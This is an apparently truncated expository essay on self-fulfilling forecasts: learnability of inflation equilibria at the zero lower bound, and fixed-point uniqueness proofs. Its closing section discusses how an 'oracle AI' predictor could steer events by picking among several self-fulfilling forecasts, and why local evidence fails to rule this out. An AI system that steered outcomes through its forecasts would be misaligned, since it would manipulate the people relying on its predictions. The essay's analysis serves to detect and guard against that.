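If people expect 0% inflation, actual inflation is 0.67%. If they notice the error and then expect 0.67%, inflation is 1.11%. If they keep revising this way, inflation next rises to 1.41% and approaches the 2% target. The gap to the target shrinks by a third at each step.

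People rarely drop a forecast after a single observation. In models of *adaptive learning*, they move it only part of the way:

new forecast = old forecast + gain × (latest inflation − old forecast).

A gain of 1 produces the sequence above. People who average all the data they have seen use a gain that falls over time, while people who give recent data more weight keep it constant. An equilibrium is *learnable* if forecasts that start close to it converge to it. The usual test is *E-stability*, which requires forecasts to converge when people continually adjust them towards the resulting outcomes. With a single forecast, an equilibrium passes if raising the forecast by one point raises the outcome by less than one point. At the target the outcome rises by 0.67 points, so the target is learnable.

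With learning, the 1.5 in the central bank's rule shrinks gaps instead of enlarging them. Under perfect foresight, a gap this year requires a gap 1.5 times as large next year. Learners base their forecast on the past, so this year's gap is the gap they expect next year divided by 1.5.

Convergence can still be very slow. With a constant gain of 1/30, the gap takes about 62 years to halve. If people average all past data, the gap halves only once their record is eight times as long.

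The lower steady state of −2% fails the test. If people expect −1.9%, lenders require an interest rate of 0.1%, and the central bank sets that rate when inflation is −0.6%. A forecast 0.1 points above the steady state therefore leads to inflation 1.4 points above it, and people revise their forecast upwards. Even a forecast of exactly −2% might not produce −2% this year, because the central bank sets a zero rate whenever inflation is at or below −0.67%.

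The model has no outcome for inflation forecasts below −2%. If people expect −3%, they can earn a real return of 3% by holding cash. That is more than the 2% at which they are content to spend the same amount every year, so they all try to postpone spending. Output in the example cannot fall, and no inflation rate this year would make people buy all of it.

The smooth exponential rule from the earlier sections has steady states at 4.2% and 0.7%, and it shows more clearly what happens on either side of the lower one. The table starts from two forecasts and assumes that people always expect the inflation they have just seen.

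| Step | Starting from a forecast of 1% | Starting from a forecast of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15% | 0.36% |
| 2 | 1.36% | 0.12% |
| 3 | 1.64% | −0.35% |
| 4 | 1.97% | −1.49% |
| 5 | 2.34% | −7.7% |

The forecasts in the first column keep rising towards 4.2%. In the second column, lenders would accept a negative rate after the fifth step. This rule never gives a negative rate, so the model again has no outcome. The steady state at 0.7% separates forecasts that recover from forecasts that collapse.

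People who learn by revising their beliefs to match what happens would not settle on expecting the slide from the target to the trap. Suppose they believe that the gap between inflation and the target is multiplied by *b* every year, and that they know last year's inflation but not yet this year's. They expect next year's gap to be b² times last year's, which makes this year's gap b²/1.5 times last year's. If they believe *b* is 1.5, the gap grows as they expect. But if they believe it is 1.4, the gap grows by a factor of only 1.31, and if they believe it is 1.6, by a factor of 1.71. In both cases the actual factor is further from 1.5 than the one they believed in, so revising their belief to match it makes their error larger.

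### Deflationary spirals

The standard example cannot show a slump because output is fixed in it. *Liquidity Traps, Learning and Stagnation* (Evans, Guse and Honkapohja, 2007) studies learning in a sticky-price model similar to that of Benhabib and colleagues. People in the model forecast next period's inflation and consumption by estimating the average of each from past data. These forecasts and the central bank's rule determine current inflation and consumption, which people then use in their next forecast.

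If the cost of changing prices is low enough, the target is learnable and the low-inflation steady state is a saddle. Under perfect foresight, expectations could put the economy anywhere on the saddle's stable arm. When people instead forecast from past data, the economy reaches the lower steady state only if their forecasts happen to lie exactly on the arm. The arm separates forecasts that lead back to the target from forecasts that start a deflationary spiral.

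The spiral begins when people expect slightly less inflation than in the lower steady state. The interest rate has little room to fall, so the real rate rises. Households spend less and firms cut their prices. People then see lower consumption and lower inflation, so they forecast even less of both for the next period. Nothing in the model stops this process. Evans and colleagues think that in practice something would eventually change, most plausibly because policymakers would respond with major policy changes.

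In one of their simulations, the inflation target is 2% and inflation in the lower steady state is −2.5%. They start the economy at the target, then lower the inflation forecast from 2% to 1% and the consumption forecast by about 8%, which is just enough to start a spiral. Expected inflation is then still far above the lower steady state, so a central bank that watched only inflation forecasts would miss the danger.

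They next look for a policy that prevents spirals. Cutting the interest rate almost to zero whenever inflation would otherwise fall below a threshold helps, but a second steady state remains where the Fisher line meets the floor, and it is again a saddle. They therefore add government purchases. If the lowest possible interest rate does not keep inflation at the threshold, the government buys as much as is needed to keep it there.

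With a threshold between the two steady states, the target becomes the only steady state, and in their numerical example forecasts converge to it from any starting point. If the threshold is zero inflation and the policy is in place from the start, lower interest rates are enough to deal with the 8% shock. An 11% drop in expected consumption also requires some government purchases. If the government adopts the policy long after the spiral begins, consumption falls further and public debt rises more.

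A threshold for output doesn't work as well. The government can keep output up by buying more while private consumption continues to fall. As consumption falls, an additional sale becomes more valuable to firms' owners, so they cut prices further and the deflation continues.

An inflation threshold can also be too low. If it is below the original lower steady state, policy can create a new low-inflation steady state at the threshold, which people would learn to expect.

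The households in this model look only one period ahead, but the same danger appears when they plan over an infinite horizon. *Liquidity Traps and Expectation Dynamics* (Benhabib, Evans and Honkapohja, 2012) studies that case and again finds that the target is locally but not globally stable. Replacing perfect foresight with learning removes the slide into the trap, but large pessimistic shocks can still lead to deflationary paths that are worse than the trap.

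### One learnable equilibrium at the zero bound

In work from 2016 to 2018, Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Benjamin Johannsen asked whether learnability can determine which equilibrium to use when the floor binds. Eichenbaum explains in *Comments on the Zero Lower Bound* that they kept the nonlinear equations of the standard new-Keynesian model and considered both costly price changes and Calvo pricing. They found exactly one learnable equilibrium among the *minimum-state* equilibria, in which output and inflation depend only on current conditions that matter for the economy.

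The one-year slump in the previous section shows how such a result can arise. In that economy, a 1% shortfall in output lowers inflation by 2 points, and output this year can be either normal or 2% below normal.

Suppose people expect output to be 2.5% below normal. Inflation is then −5%, the nominal rate is zero and the real rate is 5%, three points above normal, so output is 3% below normal. If they expect output to be 1.5% below normal, the real rate is 3% and output is only 1% below normal. The outcome is always twice as far from −2% as the forecast, so people who revise their forecasts toward outcomes will not learn to expect the slump.

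People can learn to expect normal output, but only if they revise their forecasts gradually. If they expect output to be 0.5% below normal, the central bank cuts its rate so much that output is 0.5% above normal. If the same situation recurred and people always expected the last outcome, their forecasts would alternate between 0.5% below and 0.5% above normal forever. If they moved their forecast only halfway towards the outcome, they would expect normal output the next time and be right.

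Eichenbaum cares which equilibrium is selected because public spending at the interest-rate floor can have very different effects in each. He simulates people who expect next period's values to equal last period's. In that simulation, an extra dollar of government purchases soon raises output by more than a dollar, and the effect converges to its size in the learnable equilibrium.

Eichenbaum takes his criterion from Robert Lucas, who suggested in 1986 that when a model has many equilibria, people who adapt to experience would never reach most of them. Eichenbaum thinks economists should disregard any equilibrium that is not learnable. He adds that a slight departure from rational expectations can eliminate the multiplicity of equilibria. In a model by Xavier Gabaix, people underestimate how much future events will affect them, and only one bounded equilibrium exists even if the central bank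 never changes its interest rate.

### A household that learns by trial and error

In adaptive learning, people update their forecasts but otherwise behave as economic theory prescribes. Chen and colleagues also drop the assumption that behavior follows theory. They use *deep reinforcement learning*, in which a neural network makes a household's decisions about how much to spend, how many bonds to hold and how long to work. The network is given no information about how the economy works. After each decision, the simulated economy returns a level of utility, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make choices with higher long-run utility more likely.

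Prices in this economy are flexible, and the central bank follows a smooth rule with steady states at 1% and 0.14% inflation per quarter. Chen and colleagues trained the household near each steady state under two tax policies. Under one, taxes rise enough with government debt to stabilise it, and under the other, they do not respond to debt. The table compares the results with what the researchers derive for adaptive learning.

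| Steady state | Taxes stabilise the debt | Taxes do not respond to debt |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Both kinds of learner reach it | Only the neural network reaches it |
| Low inflation | Only the neural network reaches it | Both kinds of learner reach it |

The network therefore learned both steady states under both tax policies. It was less precise at the low-inflation steady state, where inflation was about 0.01 points off but money holdings were more than 7% off on average. Chen and colleagues attribute this lower precision to the central bank's weaker response at low inflation and to the small effect of money balances on utility there.

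They attribute the difference from adaptive learning to what each learner responds to. An adaptive learner's forecasts follow the economy's equations near a steady state, and if those equations push forecasts away, the learner never reaches it. The network adjusts its choices to raise lifetime utility, so it can improve on a choice that moves away from the steady state.

This is weaker evidence for the second steady state than it may seem. Before each experiment, the researchers limited the household's spending to a range around the steady state they were studying. At normal output, the range for the low-inflation experiments allows inflation of between 0% and 0.3% a quarter, which excludes the target. The experiments therefore did not test which of the two steady states the network would reach. Chen and colleagues warn that with a wider range, it might settle at a point between them, which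 would not be an equilibrium.

The household is also the economy's only source of private demand, so its own spending sets the price level. In the usual model, each household is too small to affect prices and has to guess what the others will do. A single learner has no other households to guess about, and Chen and colleagues left economies with several learners for later work.

### What learnability leaves open

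The studies disagree about the second steady state because learnability depends on how people learn and how policy responds. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their result is sensitive to the form of the interest-rate rule, citing a 2007 paper by Stefano Eusepi. Eusepi finds that the target is the only possible long-run outcome if the central bank responds to last period's inflation, which Bullard calls comforting. But Bullard also notes that many other paths are possible when the details of the model change, including some that converge to the low-inflation steady state.

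Eichenbaum assumes a constant gain for simplicity, and points out that people who forecast this way do not need to know the central bank's formula. Economists could try to narrow down the possible learning rules by studying how people forecast. But people in an economy near the target have seen little of what happens far from it, so their past forecasts may not show how they would revise their expectations in a severe slump.

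Even a single, agreed learning rule may leave more than one equilibrium. In the bank-run example near the start, the newspaper's forecast is correct at 10%, 60% and 90%. Suppose the newspaper gradually moves its forecast towards the frequency of runs it observes. Raising the forecast by one point raises the probability of a run by 0.4 points near 10% and by 0.64 points near 90%, so small errors shrink and both forecasts are learnable. Near 60%, the effect is about 1.2 points, so small errors grow and that forecast is not learnable.

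Other equilibria still exist even when only one is learnable. Under the exponential rule, inflation will be 0.7% if everyone expects it to be, whatever their reason. People who average past data are unlikely to arrive at exactly that forecast, but they could all adopt it from a source they trusted, and they would then have no errors to learn from. A claim about which equilibrium people will find needs evidence about how they form forecasts, and it doesn't prove that only one equilibrium exists.

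### Japan and the United States on one graph

In a 2010 article, Bullard plotted the central bank's interest rate against core inflation for Japan and the United States, for each month from January 2002 to May 2010. The same graph shows the Fisher line and the policy rule, which cross at 2.3% and −0.5% inflation.

The Japanese and American data never overlap. Japanese inflation stayed between −1.5% and 0.5%, within about a point of the lower crossing, and the Bank of Japan's rate was mostly between zero and 0.5%. The American data lie above and to the right, with inflation never above 3% and below 1% only towards the end of the period. By May 2010, however, the United States was about as close to the lower crossing as it had been in recent times, and the Federal Reserve had promised to keep its rate near zero for an "extended period". Bullard feared that this promise might lead people to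 expect deflation.

He used the graph to criticise economists who dismiss the second steady state because it is not learnable, a view he had been associated with through his own research. He now called it a form of "denial", because at least one large economy seemed to have reached that steady state. Defenders of the view would have to explain what made Japan different, and he had not seen a convincing explanation.

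Bullard did not find the perfect-foresight account of how an economy reaches the second steady state compelling either. It requires people to foresee a long series of swings in inflation and interest rates, followed by a sudden arrival at the low rate. His graph supports the existence of a second steady state, but not this path to it.

Even the evidence for a second steady state is limited. Bullard assumed a real rate of 0.5% for both countries. With that real rate and a nominal rate near zero, the Fisher equation implies inflation near −0.5% once inflation is steady and expected, whatever brought the nominal rate down. Persistently weak demand could produce similar data, as Cuba-Borda and Singh's comparison suggests.

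Borağan Aruoba, Pablo Cuba-Borda and Frank Schorfheide took a more formal approach in *Macroeconomic Dynamics Near the ZLB* (2018). In their model, a sunspot can move the economy from a regime with inflation near the target to one with deflation and interest rates near zero. They estimated the model and used a statistical filter to infer which regime Japan and the United States were in. On balance, they found that Japan had moved to the deflation regime in the late 1990s and that the United States had not done so after the 2008 financial crisis, though the results depended somewhat on the details of the model. These findings agree with Bullard's graph, and the model also allows for shocks that could have lowered interest rates without a change of regime. But researchers can use such a filter to compare only the explanations they build into the model.

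### The long quiet spell at zero

Bullard's fear for the United States did not come true. In *Michelson-Morley, Fisher, and Occam* (2018), Cochrane argues that inflation's stability was itself important evidence. Inflation had been stable even though short-term interest rates had been near zero for almost a decade in the United States, the United Kingdom and the rest of Europe, and for three decades in Japan. The title refers to the 1887 experiment in which Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the ether, the supposed medium for light.

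Cochrane argues that if people form expectations from past inflation, an economy with its interest rate stuck at the floor should fall into a deflationary spiral, but no economy did. If people have rational expectations, a fixed interest rate allows sunspots to move inflation, so inflation should have become more volatile. Cochrane's *Lessons from the Quiet Zero Lower Bound* reports that American inflation was, if anything, less volatile than before. He considers the evidence against spirals clear and the evidence against sunspots almost as clear. He favours a model with sticky prices in which fiscal policy selects the equilibrium.

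The sunspot argument is the weaker of the two. The equations permit sunspots at the floor but do not require them, so quiet inflation is also an equilibrium. Cochrane can reasonably object that a theory that allows both quiet and volatile inflation does not explain why inflation was quiet for so long.

Eichenbaum disputes the premise for the United States. In new-Keynesian models, multiplicity depends on how long people expect the interest rate to stay fixed, and Americans did not expect it to stay at zero for long. Futures prices consistently implied that the Federal Reserve would raise its rate much sooner than it did. He also cites a 2014 study in which Eric Swanson and John Williams measured how strongly bond yields reacted to economic news and concluded that, until August 2011, investors expected the floor to constrain policy for only a few quarters.

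This reply works less well for Japan, where people had many more years to get used to low rates. Eichenbaum says he is not entirely sure why Japan has had low interest rates and low inflation. But he finds it "wildly implausible" that the country was in an equilibrium that is not learnable, because staying there would have required that nobody make even a tiny forecasting error for twenty years.

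That objection assumes that small errors grow quickly, but they may not. With the exponential rule, a forecast near the lower steady state leads to an outcome 1.6 times as far from it as the forecast was. If people use a gain of 1/30, as Evans and colleagues assume in their simulations, the forecast error grows by 2% per period and takes about 35 periods to double. That is 35 years if people revise their forecasts annually, or almost nine years if they revise them quarterly. So an economy could stay near an unlearnable steady state for a long time even if forecasts are imperfect.

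The same arithmetic weakens Cochrane's evidence against spirals, since a spiral that starts near the lower steady state may be barely visible for decades. Both points depend on the shape of the rule and on how often the economy is disturbed. In the standard example, where the floor is flat, inflation jumps to about −0.6% as soon as people expect slightly more than −2%. Large shocks would push forecasts away from the lower steady state much faster than small errors do.

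### Japan after deflation

Japan has since moved away from the lower crossing. Consumer prices excluding fresh food rose by 2.3% in 2022, 3.1% in 2023, 2.5% in 2024 and 3.1% in 2025, according to the official index. The Bank of Japan had kept its policy rate at −0.1% since 2016. It ended negative rates in March 2024 and raised its rate to 0.25% in July 2024, 0.5% in January 2025 and 0.75% in December 2025.

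These figures rule out the simplest version of the trap as a description of Japan. On a perfect-foresight path to the low-inflation steady state, people correctly expect low inflation forever, but if Japanese households expected that in 2010, they were mistaken. Models in which a sunspot can also end the deflation regime avoid this problem.

Learning models can account for the change too. Import prices rose sharply after the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and the yen lost much of its value. If these shocks pushed people's inflation forecasts above the boundary at the lower steady state, further learning would have moved them towards the target. But higher import costs would raise measured inflation in almost any model, and demand may have recovered for other reasons, so the return of inflation does not show which account of the earlier period was correct.

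It also does not show that Japan has reached the target steady state. With Bullard's real rate of 0.5%, inflation of 3.1% could last only if the nominal rate were about 3.6%, far above the Bank of Japan's rate in 2025. Either people expected inflation to fall, or the real rate that lenders required was well below Bullard's figure.

Alstadheim and Henderson proposed that a central bank could escape deflation by raising its rate. Japan's experience does not test their proposal, because Japan left deflation while the Bank of Japan was still holding its rate below zero. Inflation passed 2% in the spring of 2022, almost two years before the bank's first increase.

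## Proving that a forecast map has only one fixed point

A forecast of a single event is one number between 0 and 1, so it is much easier to study than a forecast of inflation's path. As in the bank-run example, let *p* be the published probability and f(p) the probability that results. A forecast is self-consistent if f(p) = p. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that if an AI model reports fixed points, people could try to use it only where a single, desirable fixed point exists. To do that, they would need a way to prove that no other fixed points exist.

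### Brouwer's theorem and Banach's theorem

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a continuous function has at least one fixed point if it maps a suitable set into itself. The set must be non-empty and bounded, include its boundary, and contain the straight line between any two of its points.

The numbers from 0 to 1 form such a set, and f(p) always belongs to it because f(p) is also a probability, so continuity is the only condition that can fail. Suppose regulators rescue a bank whenever the newspaper forecasts a 50% or higher chance of a run. If the chance of a run is then 10%, but is 80% after any lower forecast, no forecast is self-consistent.

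For a single probability, Brouwer's theorem reduces to the 1954 argument about vote shares. Shapiro proves this case in a few lines in his lecture notes on fixed points, and warns that the proof is much harder with more than one variable.

Banach's theorem adds uniqueness, but it needs a stronger premise. The function must again map a set into itself, and the set must be complete, which means that it has no missing limit points. There must also be a number L, strictly below 1, such that

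|f(p) − f(q)| ≤ L × |p − q|

for every two forecasts *p* and *q* in the set. Mathematicians call such a function a *contraction*. It cannot have two fixed points, because applying f would leave the distance between them unchanged, and a contraction shrinks every distance. On an interval, f is a contraction if its slope is never larger than L in size.

The premise must hold for every pair of forecasts in the set, and whoever writes the proof chooses the set. A smaller set makes the premise easier to satisfy, but the conclusion then applies only to forecasts in that set.

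### Two valid proofs with different answers

In the bank-run example, f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9), and the slope is

f′(p) = −4.5p² + 4.8p − 0.035.

The slope starts at −0.035, rises to 1.245 when the forecast is about 53%, and falls to 0.265 when the forecast is 100%. It is above one for forecasts between 30% and about 77%. Oesterheld and colleagues describe the function as monotonic, but it falls very slightly for forecasts below 0.7%.

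For forecasts from 0% to 29%, the slope of f is never larger than 0.98 in size. The resulting probabilities lie between 8% and 24%, so f maps the interval into itself. By Banach's theorem, 10% is the only fixed point in the interval, and applying f repeatedly from any forecast in the interval gives values that converge to it. For example, if the newspaper prints 29%, the probability of a run is 23.6%. If it then prints 23.6%, the probability is 18.7%, and the next values are 14.8%, 12.4% and 11.1%.

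The same method works for forecasts from 80% to 100%. The slope there is at most 0.925, the resulting probabilities lie between 82% and 95%, and 90% is the only fixed point. Both proofs are correct, but neither shows that the other fixed point exists, because each depends only on the values of f inside its own interval.

Banach's theorem cannot cover all forecasts from 0% to 100% in this example, since the slope in the middle is above one.

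### Counting crossings

If f(0) is above 0 and f(1) is below 1, neither extreme forecast is self-consistent, and the gap f(*p*) − *p* is positive at *p* = 0 and negative at *p* = 1. In the bank-run example, the gap is 8.1 percentage points at a forecast of 0% and −5.4 points at 100%.

The gap changes from positive to negative at a fixed point where f has a slope below one, and from negative to positive where the slope is above one. The two kinds of crossing alternate, and the gap starts positive and ends negative, so there is exactly one more crossing with a slope below one than with a slope above one.

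| Fixed point | Slope | Gap just below it | Gap just above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 | Positive | Negative |
| 60% | 1.225 | Negative | Positive |
| 90% | 0.64 | Positive | Negative |

The argument requires that the slope not equal one at any fixed point, because a curve with slope one there could touch the line f(p) = p without crossing it. The argument also requires the condition on the extreme forecasts. If f(p) = p², for example, the only self-consistent forecasts are 0% and 100%, so the count fails.

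It follows that if the slope is below one at every fixed point, there is only one fixed point. A slope below one at a single fixed point, such as the slope of 0.4 at the 10% forecast, does not show whether others exist. But someone who had found only the 60% forecast would know that there is at least one more on each side of it.

Economists use the same argument for markets. *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium* (Toda and Walsh, 2024) describes an economy with two goods and two consumers, who start with equal amounts of each good and have mirror-image tastes. By symmetry, the market clears when both goods have the same price. If the consumers' utility is logarithmic, this is the only equilibrium. If it is quadratic and each consumer puts a weight of 90% on their preferred good, total demand for a good rises with its price at the symmetric equilibrium. Demand must also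 exceed supply when the price is low enough, so there must be at least two more equilibria, and this example has exactly two more.

To prove uniqueness by counting, we need to know the slope at every fixed point, including any we have not found. Sometimes we can show that any fixed point would have a slope below one, wherever it was. Toda and Walsh report a result of this kind by John Geanakoplos and Kieran Walsh, who assume that consumers start with the same goods and share a utility function, differing only in the weights they put on the two goods, and that people become more willing to take a given risk as they get richer. Demand then slopes downwards at any equilibrium, so there can be only one.

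Uniqueness is easy to prove when forecasts tend to defeat themselves. Suppose a road is congested with probability 95% if the published forecast is 40% or less and with probability 5% if it is 60% or more, and the probability falls in a straight line in between. The line's slope is −4.5, so f is not a contraction. But the slope of f is never above zero, so 50% is the only self-consistent forecast. It would be hard to find by trial and error, because a forecast of 51% leads to a probability of 45.5%, which is farther from 50%.

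### Three or more outcomes

A forecast with *n* possible outcomes is a list of *n* probabilities that add up to 100%, so we can choose *n* − 1 of them freely. The slope becomes a matrix, Df, whose entries show how much each resulting probability changes when we change each free probability in the forecast. Let I be the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The *index* of a fixed point is then

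the sign of det(I − Df),

either +1 or −1. With two outcomes, this is the sign of one minus the slope, which gives the same count as before.

By the *index theorem*, the indices of all fixed points add up to +1. The theorem requires a smooth map from the set of forecasts into itself, with no fixed point on the boundary of the set (where some outcome has zero probability) or where the determinant is zero. The sum depends on the whole map. Kehoe (1980), in *An Index Theorem for General Equilibrium Models with Production*, describes each index as a whole number that depends only on local properties of the function at that point.

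In *A Rigorous Proof of the Index Theorem for Economists*, Hosoya (2022) explains that the index theorem implies a finite and odd number of equilibrium prices for market economies. That number can be large. In *Constructing Pure-Exchange Economies with Many Equilibria*, Gauthier, Kehoe and Quintin (2021) computed 15 equilibria for a model with only four consumers and four goods.

An election with three candidates shows how the index works for forecasts. A newspaper publishes each candidate's chance of winning, and voters rally to candidates who seem likely to win. If the published chances are p₁, p₂ and p₃, suppose that candidate 1's true chance becomes

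e^(4p₁) / (e^(4p₁) + e^(4p₂) + e^(4p₃)),

and likewise for the other two. This map has seven fixed points.

| Forecast | Number of such forecasts | Effect of small changes in the forecast | Index of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% for each candidate | 1 | Amplified in every direction | +1 |
| 95.4% for one candidate, 2.3% for each of the others | 3 | Damped in every direction | +1 |
| 43.7% for each of two candidates, 12.6% for the other | 3 | Amplified in one direction, damped in another | −1 |

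The indices sum to 1 + 3 − 3 = 1, as the theorem requires. If the newspaper moves a little away from the equal forecast, the true chances move 1.33 times as far. With two outcomes, this would give the equal forecast an index of −1, and we would know that other fixed points exist. With three outcomes, the determinant is (1 − 1.33) × (1 − 1.33), which is positive, so the index is +1 and we can't infer from it that the other six exist.

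*Uniqueness in the Schauder fixed point theorem* (Kellogg, 1976) gives a condition for uniqueness that can be checked without first finding the fixed points. *A Note on Kellogg's Uniqueness Theorem for Fixed Points* (Talman, 1978) states it in full. There is only one fixed point if no fixed point lies on the boundary of the set and 1 is not an eigenvalue of Df anywhere in the interior. The eigenvalue condition means that det(I − Df) is never zero in the interior. Since the determinant varies continuously, it has the same sign throughout the interior, so all fixed points have the same index. Their indices add up to +1, so there can be only one fixed point.

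With two outcomes, Kellogg's condition requires the map's slope to be below one at every forecast. Unlike Banach's condition, it doesn't limit how negative the slope can be, so the congested-road example satisfies it once we round off the map's two corners. The bank-run example fails because its slope equals one at 30% and at about 77%.

### Why the floor on interest rates changes the count

The index theorem assumes that the map takes a set into itself. Inflation expectations under an interest-rate rule with a floor violate this assumption, so a second fixed point must exist.

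Take the exponential rule, with steady states at 4.2% and 0.7%. If everyone expects inflation of *e* percent from next year on, inflation this year is

4.2 + 4 × ln((1.8 + e) / 6).

Learners follow this map in the previous section. Its slope at the target is 0.67, so the gap between outcome and expectation is positive just below the target. As *e* falls towards −1.8%, below which the model has no outcome, inflation this year falls without limit and the gap becomes negative. The gap must therefore change from negative to positive as *e* rises between these points, and it does so at 0.7%, where the slope is 1.6.

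The gap is also negative when expected inflation is very high. Since the gap is negative at both ends, there must be as many crossings with a slope above one as with a slope below one. The target is a crossing with a slope below one, so there must be another with a slope above one.

With a probability forecast, the gap cannot be negative at 0, because f(0) cannot be less than 0. One crossing with a slope below one therefore does not require any others, although two more are possible, as the bank-run example shows.

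Talman reports a referee's remark that helps to explain this difference. The crucial step in Kellogg's proof is to show that the indices add up to +1, which can hold even if the map does not take the whole set into itself. For a bounded convex set, it is enough that the map sends boundary points into the set. Under the exponential rule, expected inflation of 1% leads to inflation of 1.15%, and expected inflation of 10% leads to about 6.9%. If we consider only expectations between 1% and 10%, the count is one again and the target is the only fixed point, but only because this range leaves out the other steady state.

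Banach's theorem applies to inflation paths as well as to the constant rates we have compared so far, and in the standard example it gives a short proof of local determinacy. We consider all paths on which inflation stays between −1.9% and 10% forever, and measure the distance between two paths by their largest difference in any year. Given an expected path, inflation in each year is 2% plus two thirds of the gap between next year's expected inflation and 2%. The resulting path therefore stays between −0.6% and 7.3%, and the distance between any two paths shrinks by a third, so the target path is the only fixed point in this set.

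The proof fails if we lower the limit from −1.9% to −2%, because an expectation of −2% does not determine this year's inflation. The wider range also contains infinitely many equilibrium paths instead of one, because it includes falling paths that end at −2%.

### Checking the remaining forecasts

If a local proof covers one interval of forecasts, we can look for fixed points elsewhere by checking a finite number of forecasts, provided we know a bound L on the size of the slope of f. The gap f(p) − p then changes by at most 1 + L per unit change in p.

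Suppose we calculate the gap on a grid of forecasts spaced *h* apart. Every forecast in the range lies within h/2 of a grid point. If one of them were a fixed point, its gap would be zero, and the gap at the nearest grid point could be at most (1 + L)h/2. So if

|f(p) − p| > (1 + L)h/2

at every grid point outside the interval, there is no fixed point outside it.

In the bank-run example, L is 1.245. With grid points one percentage point apart, the test succeeds only where the gap is larger than 1.12 points in either direction. Above 29%, it fails at forecasts from 56% to 65% and from 87% to 92%, and succeeds everywhere else. A finer grid would narrow these two ranges, but the test would always fail near 60% and 90% because there are fixed points there. The gap is negative at 55% and positive at 66%, which proves that there is a fixed point between them.

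Now suppose that deposit insurance lowers the probability of a run by 3 percentage points, whatever the newspaper prints. The slope at each forecast is unchanged, and f still maps the interval from 0% to 29% into itself, so the local proof still works, although the fixed point moves from 10% to about 5.6%. The other two fixed points disappear because the largest gap above 60%, at a forecast of about 77%, falls from 2.2 points to −0.8. If insurance lowered the probability by only 2 points, there would still be three fixed points.

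The one-point grid cannot confirm this, because 0.8 points is less than the required 1.12. But a failed test does not prove that another fixed point exists. With grid points half a percentage point apart, the requirement falls to 0.56 points, and all 143 grid points from 29% to 100% pass. Together with the local proof, this shows that 5.6% is the only self-consistent forecast. Banach's theorem cannot prove this for the whole range, because the slope is still above one between 30% and 77%.

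Knowing more about the slope sometimes allows a coarser grid. Above 29%, the slope in this example lies between 0.265 and 1.245, so the gap changes by at most 0.735 per unit instead of 2.245. A two-point spacing is then fine enough, which reduces the number of checks to 37.

The bound on the slope has to come from outside the test, because the gaps we calculated would not reveal a narrow spike in f between two grid points. Such a spike might occur if readers react sharply when a forecast passes some threshold. Assuming that each reader behaves sensibly would not necessarily rule this out. Toda and Walsh describe theorems from the 1970s by Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu, which show that consumers with standard preferences can together produce almost any continuous pattern of market demand. There is no obvious reason why readers' combined reaction to a forecast should be simpler.

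The test also treats f(p) as known. If we had to estimate it from the frequency of bank runs, we would need enough data to distinguish a small gap from zero. At a forecast of about 77%, the gap with insurance is 0.8 percentage points. To detect it with 95% confidence, we would need to observe more than 11,000 comparable banks after the same forecast, however fine the grid.

### The cost of more outcomes

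The same test works for more outcomes if we replace h/2 with the largest distance from any forecast to its nearest grid point. But the grid grows quickly with the number of outcomes. The table gives the number of forecasts in the grid when every probability is a whole percentage.

| Outcomes | Forecasts to check |
|---|---|
| 2 | 101 |
| 3 | 5,151 |
| 4 | 176,851 |
| 5 | About 4.6 million |
| 10 | About 4.3 trillion |

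A local proof also covers a smaller share of the possible forecasts as the number of outcomes grows. Suppose it covers every forecast that gives one particular outcome a probability of at least 71%. With two outcomes, that is 29% of all possible forecasts, compared with about 8% with three outcomes and less than 1% with five.

Economists face the same problem when they test large models of an economy. Dakhlia (1997), in *Testing for a unique equilibrium in applied general equilibrium models*, describes how in 1985 Timothy Kehoe and John Whalley checked a model of the US economy on a grid. This was feasible because they had reduced the equations to a problem with a single price. Each additional relative price adds a dimension to the grid, so the number of calculations grows exponentially.

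A similar reduction may be possible for forecasts. If readers of a forecast with ten outcomes react only to the probability of the worst one, that number determines all ten resulting probabilities. We then need to check self-consistency only for the worst outcome's probability, which takes a one-dimensional grid.

Dakhlia's method avoids the grid. He gradually changes the economy he is testing into one known to have a single equilibrium. If the original has several, the number of equilibria must change somewhere along the way, at a *critical* economy where the relevant determinant is zero. He therefore searches for a critical economy instead of a second equilibrium. In his example, a two-good economy with three equilibria, he finds a critical economy about 3% of the way along the path.

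We can do the same in the original bank-run example, without insurance, by making readers less responsive. Let *t* be the strength of their response, and replace f(p) with

0.1 + t × (f(p) − 0.1).

At *t* = 0, the probability of a run is 10% whatever the newspaper prints, so 10% is the only self-consistent forecast. It remains the only one until *t* reaches about 0.967, when a second appears at 75%, where the curve just touches the line. As *t* increases further, the second forecast splits into two, which move apart and reach 60% and 90% at *t* = 1. If readers responded 4% less strongly than they do at *t* = 1, 10% would be the only self-consistent forecast.

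With more outcomes, this method adds just one unknown, *t*, to the probabilities. But Dakhlia warns that finding a critical economy does not prove that the original has several equilibria, because their number may change more than once along the path. A search that finds nothing proves uniqueness only if the algorithm is guaranteed to find a critical economy whenever one exists. He adapted his equations so that the search worked in his two-good example, but left a general guarantee for future research.

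## What the result implies for an artificial predictor

To show that a forecast is the only self-consistent one, we need to know how people would react to forecasts that nobody has published. An operator of an AI system might hope to avoid this by arguing from the system's record. Oesterheld and colleagues have in mind an *oracle AI*, a system that makes forecasts but does not pursue goals of its own. Such a system could still steer events if several forecasts would come true and it could pick one. The operator's argument against this danger has three steps:

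1. Near its present forecast, the predictor has little influence. When it changes its forecast slightly, the probability of the event changes by much less.
2. Therefore, the present forecast is the only self-consistent one.
3. Therefore, the predictor cannot choose among self-fulfilling forecasts.

The operator can test the first statement by varying the forecast a little and watching what happens. The second does not follow from the first, for the same reason that local determinacy does not imply global determinacy. Weak influence near the present forecast shows only that no other self-consistent forecast is close by. The third statement depends on the second and on the predictor publishing self-consistent forecasts.

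### A stabiliser that runs out

Consider an invented example. Every week, a government agency publishes an AI system's forecast of the probability that a region's filling stations will run out of fuel. Drivers who expect a shortage fill their tanks, which makes a shortage more likely. If the government did nothing, each additional point in the forecast would add two points to the probability. But the government has a fuel reserve and releases more of it when the forecast is higher, which offsets nine tenths of the effect. At a forecast of 50%, the reserve runs out. The probability of a shortage is then

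f(p) = 0.1 + 0.2p, for forecasts up to 0.5

f(p) = 0.2 + 2(p − 0.5), for higher forecasts, but never above 0.95.

| Forecast | Resulting probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|
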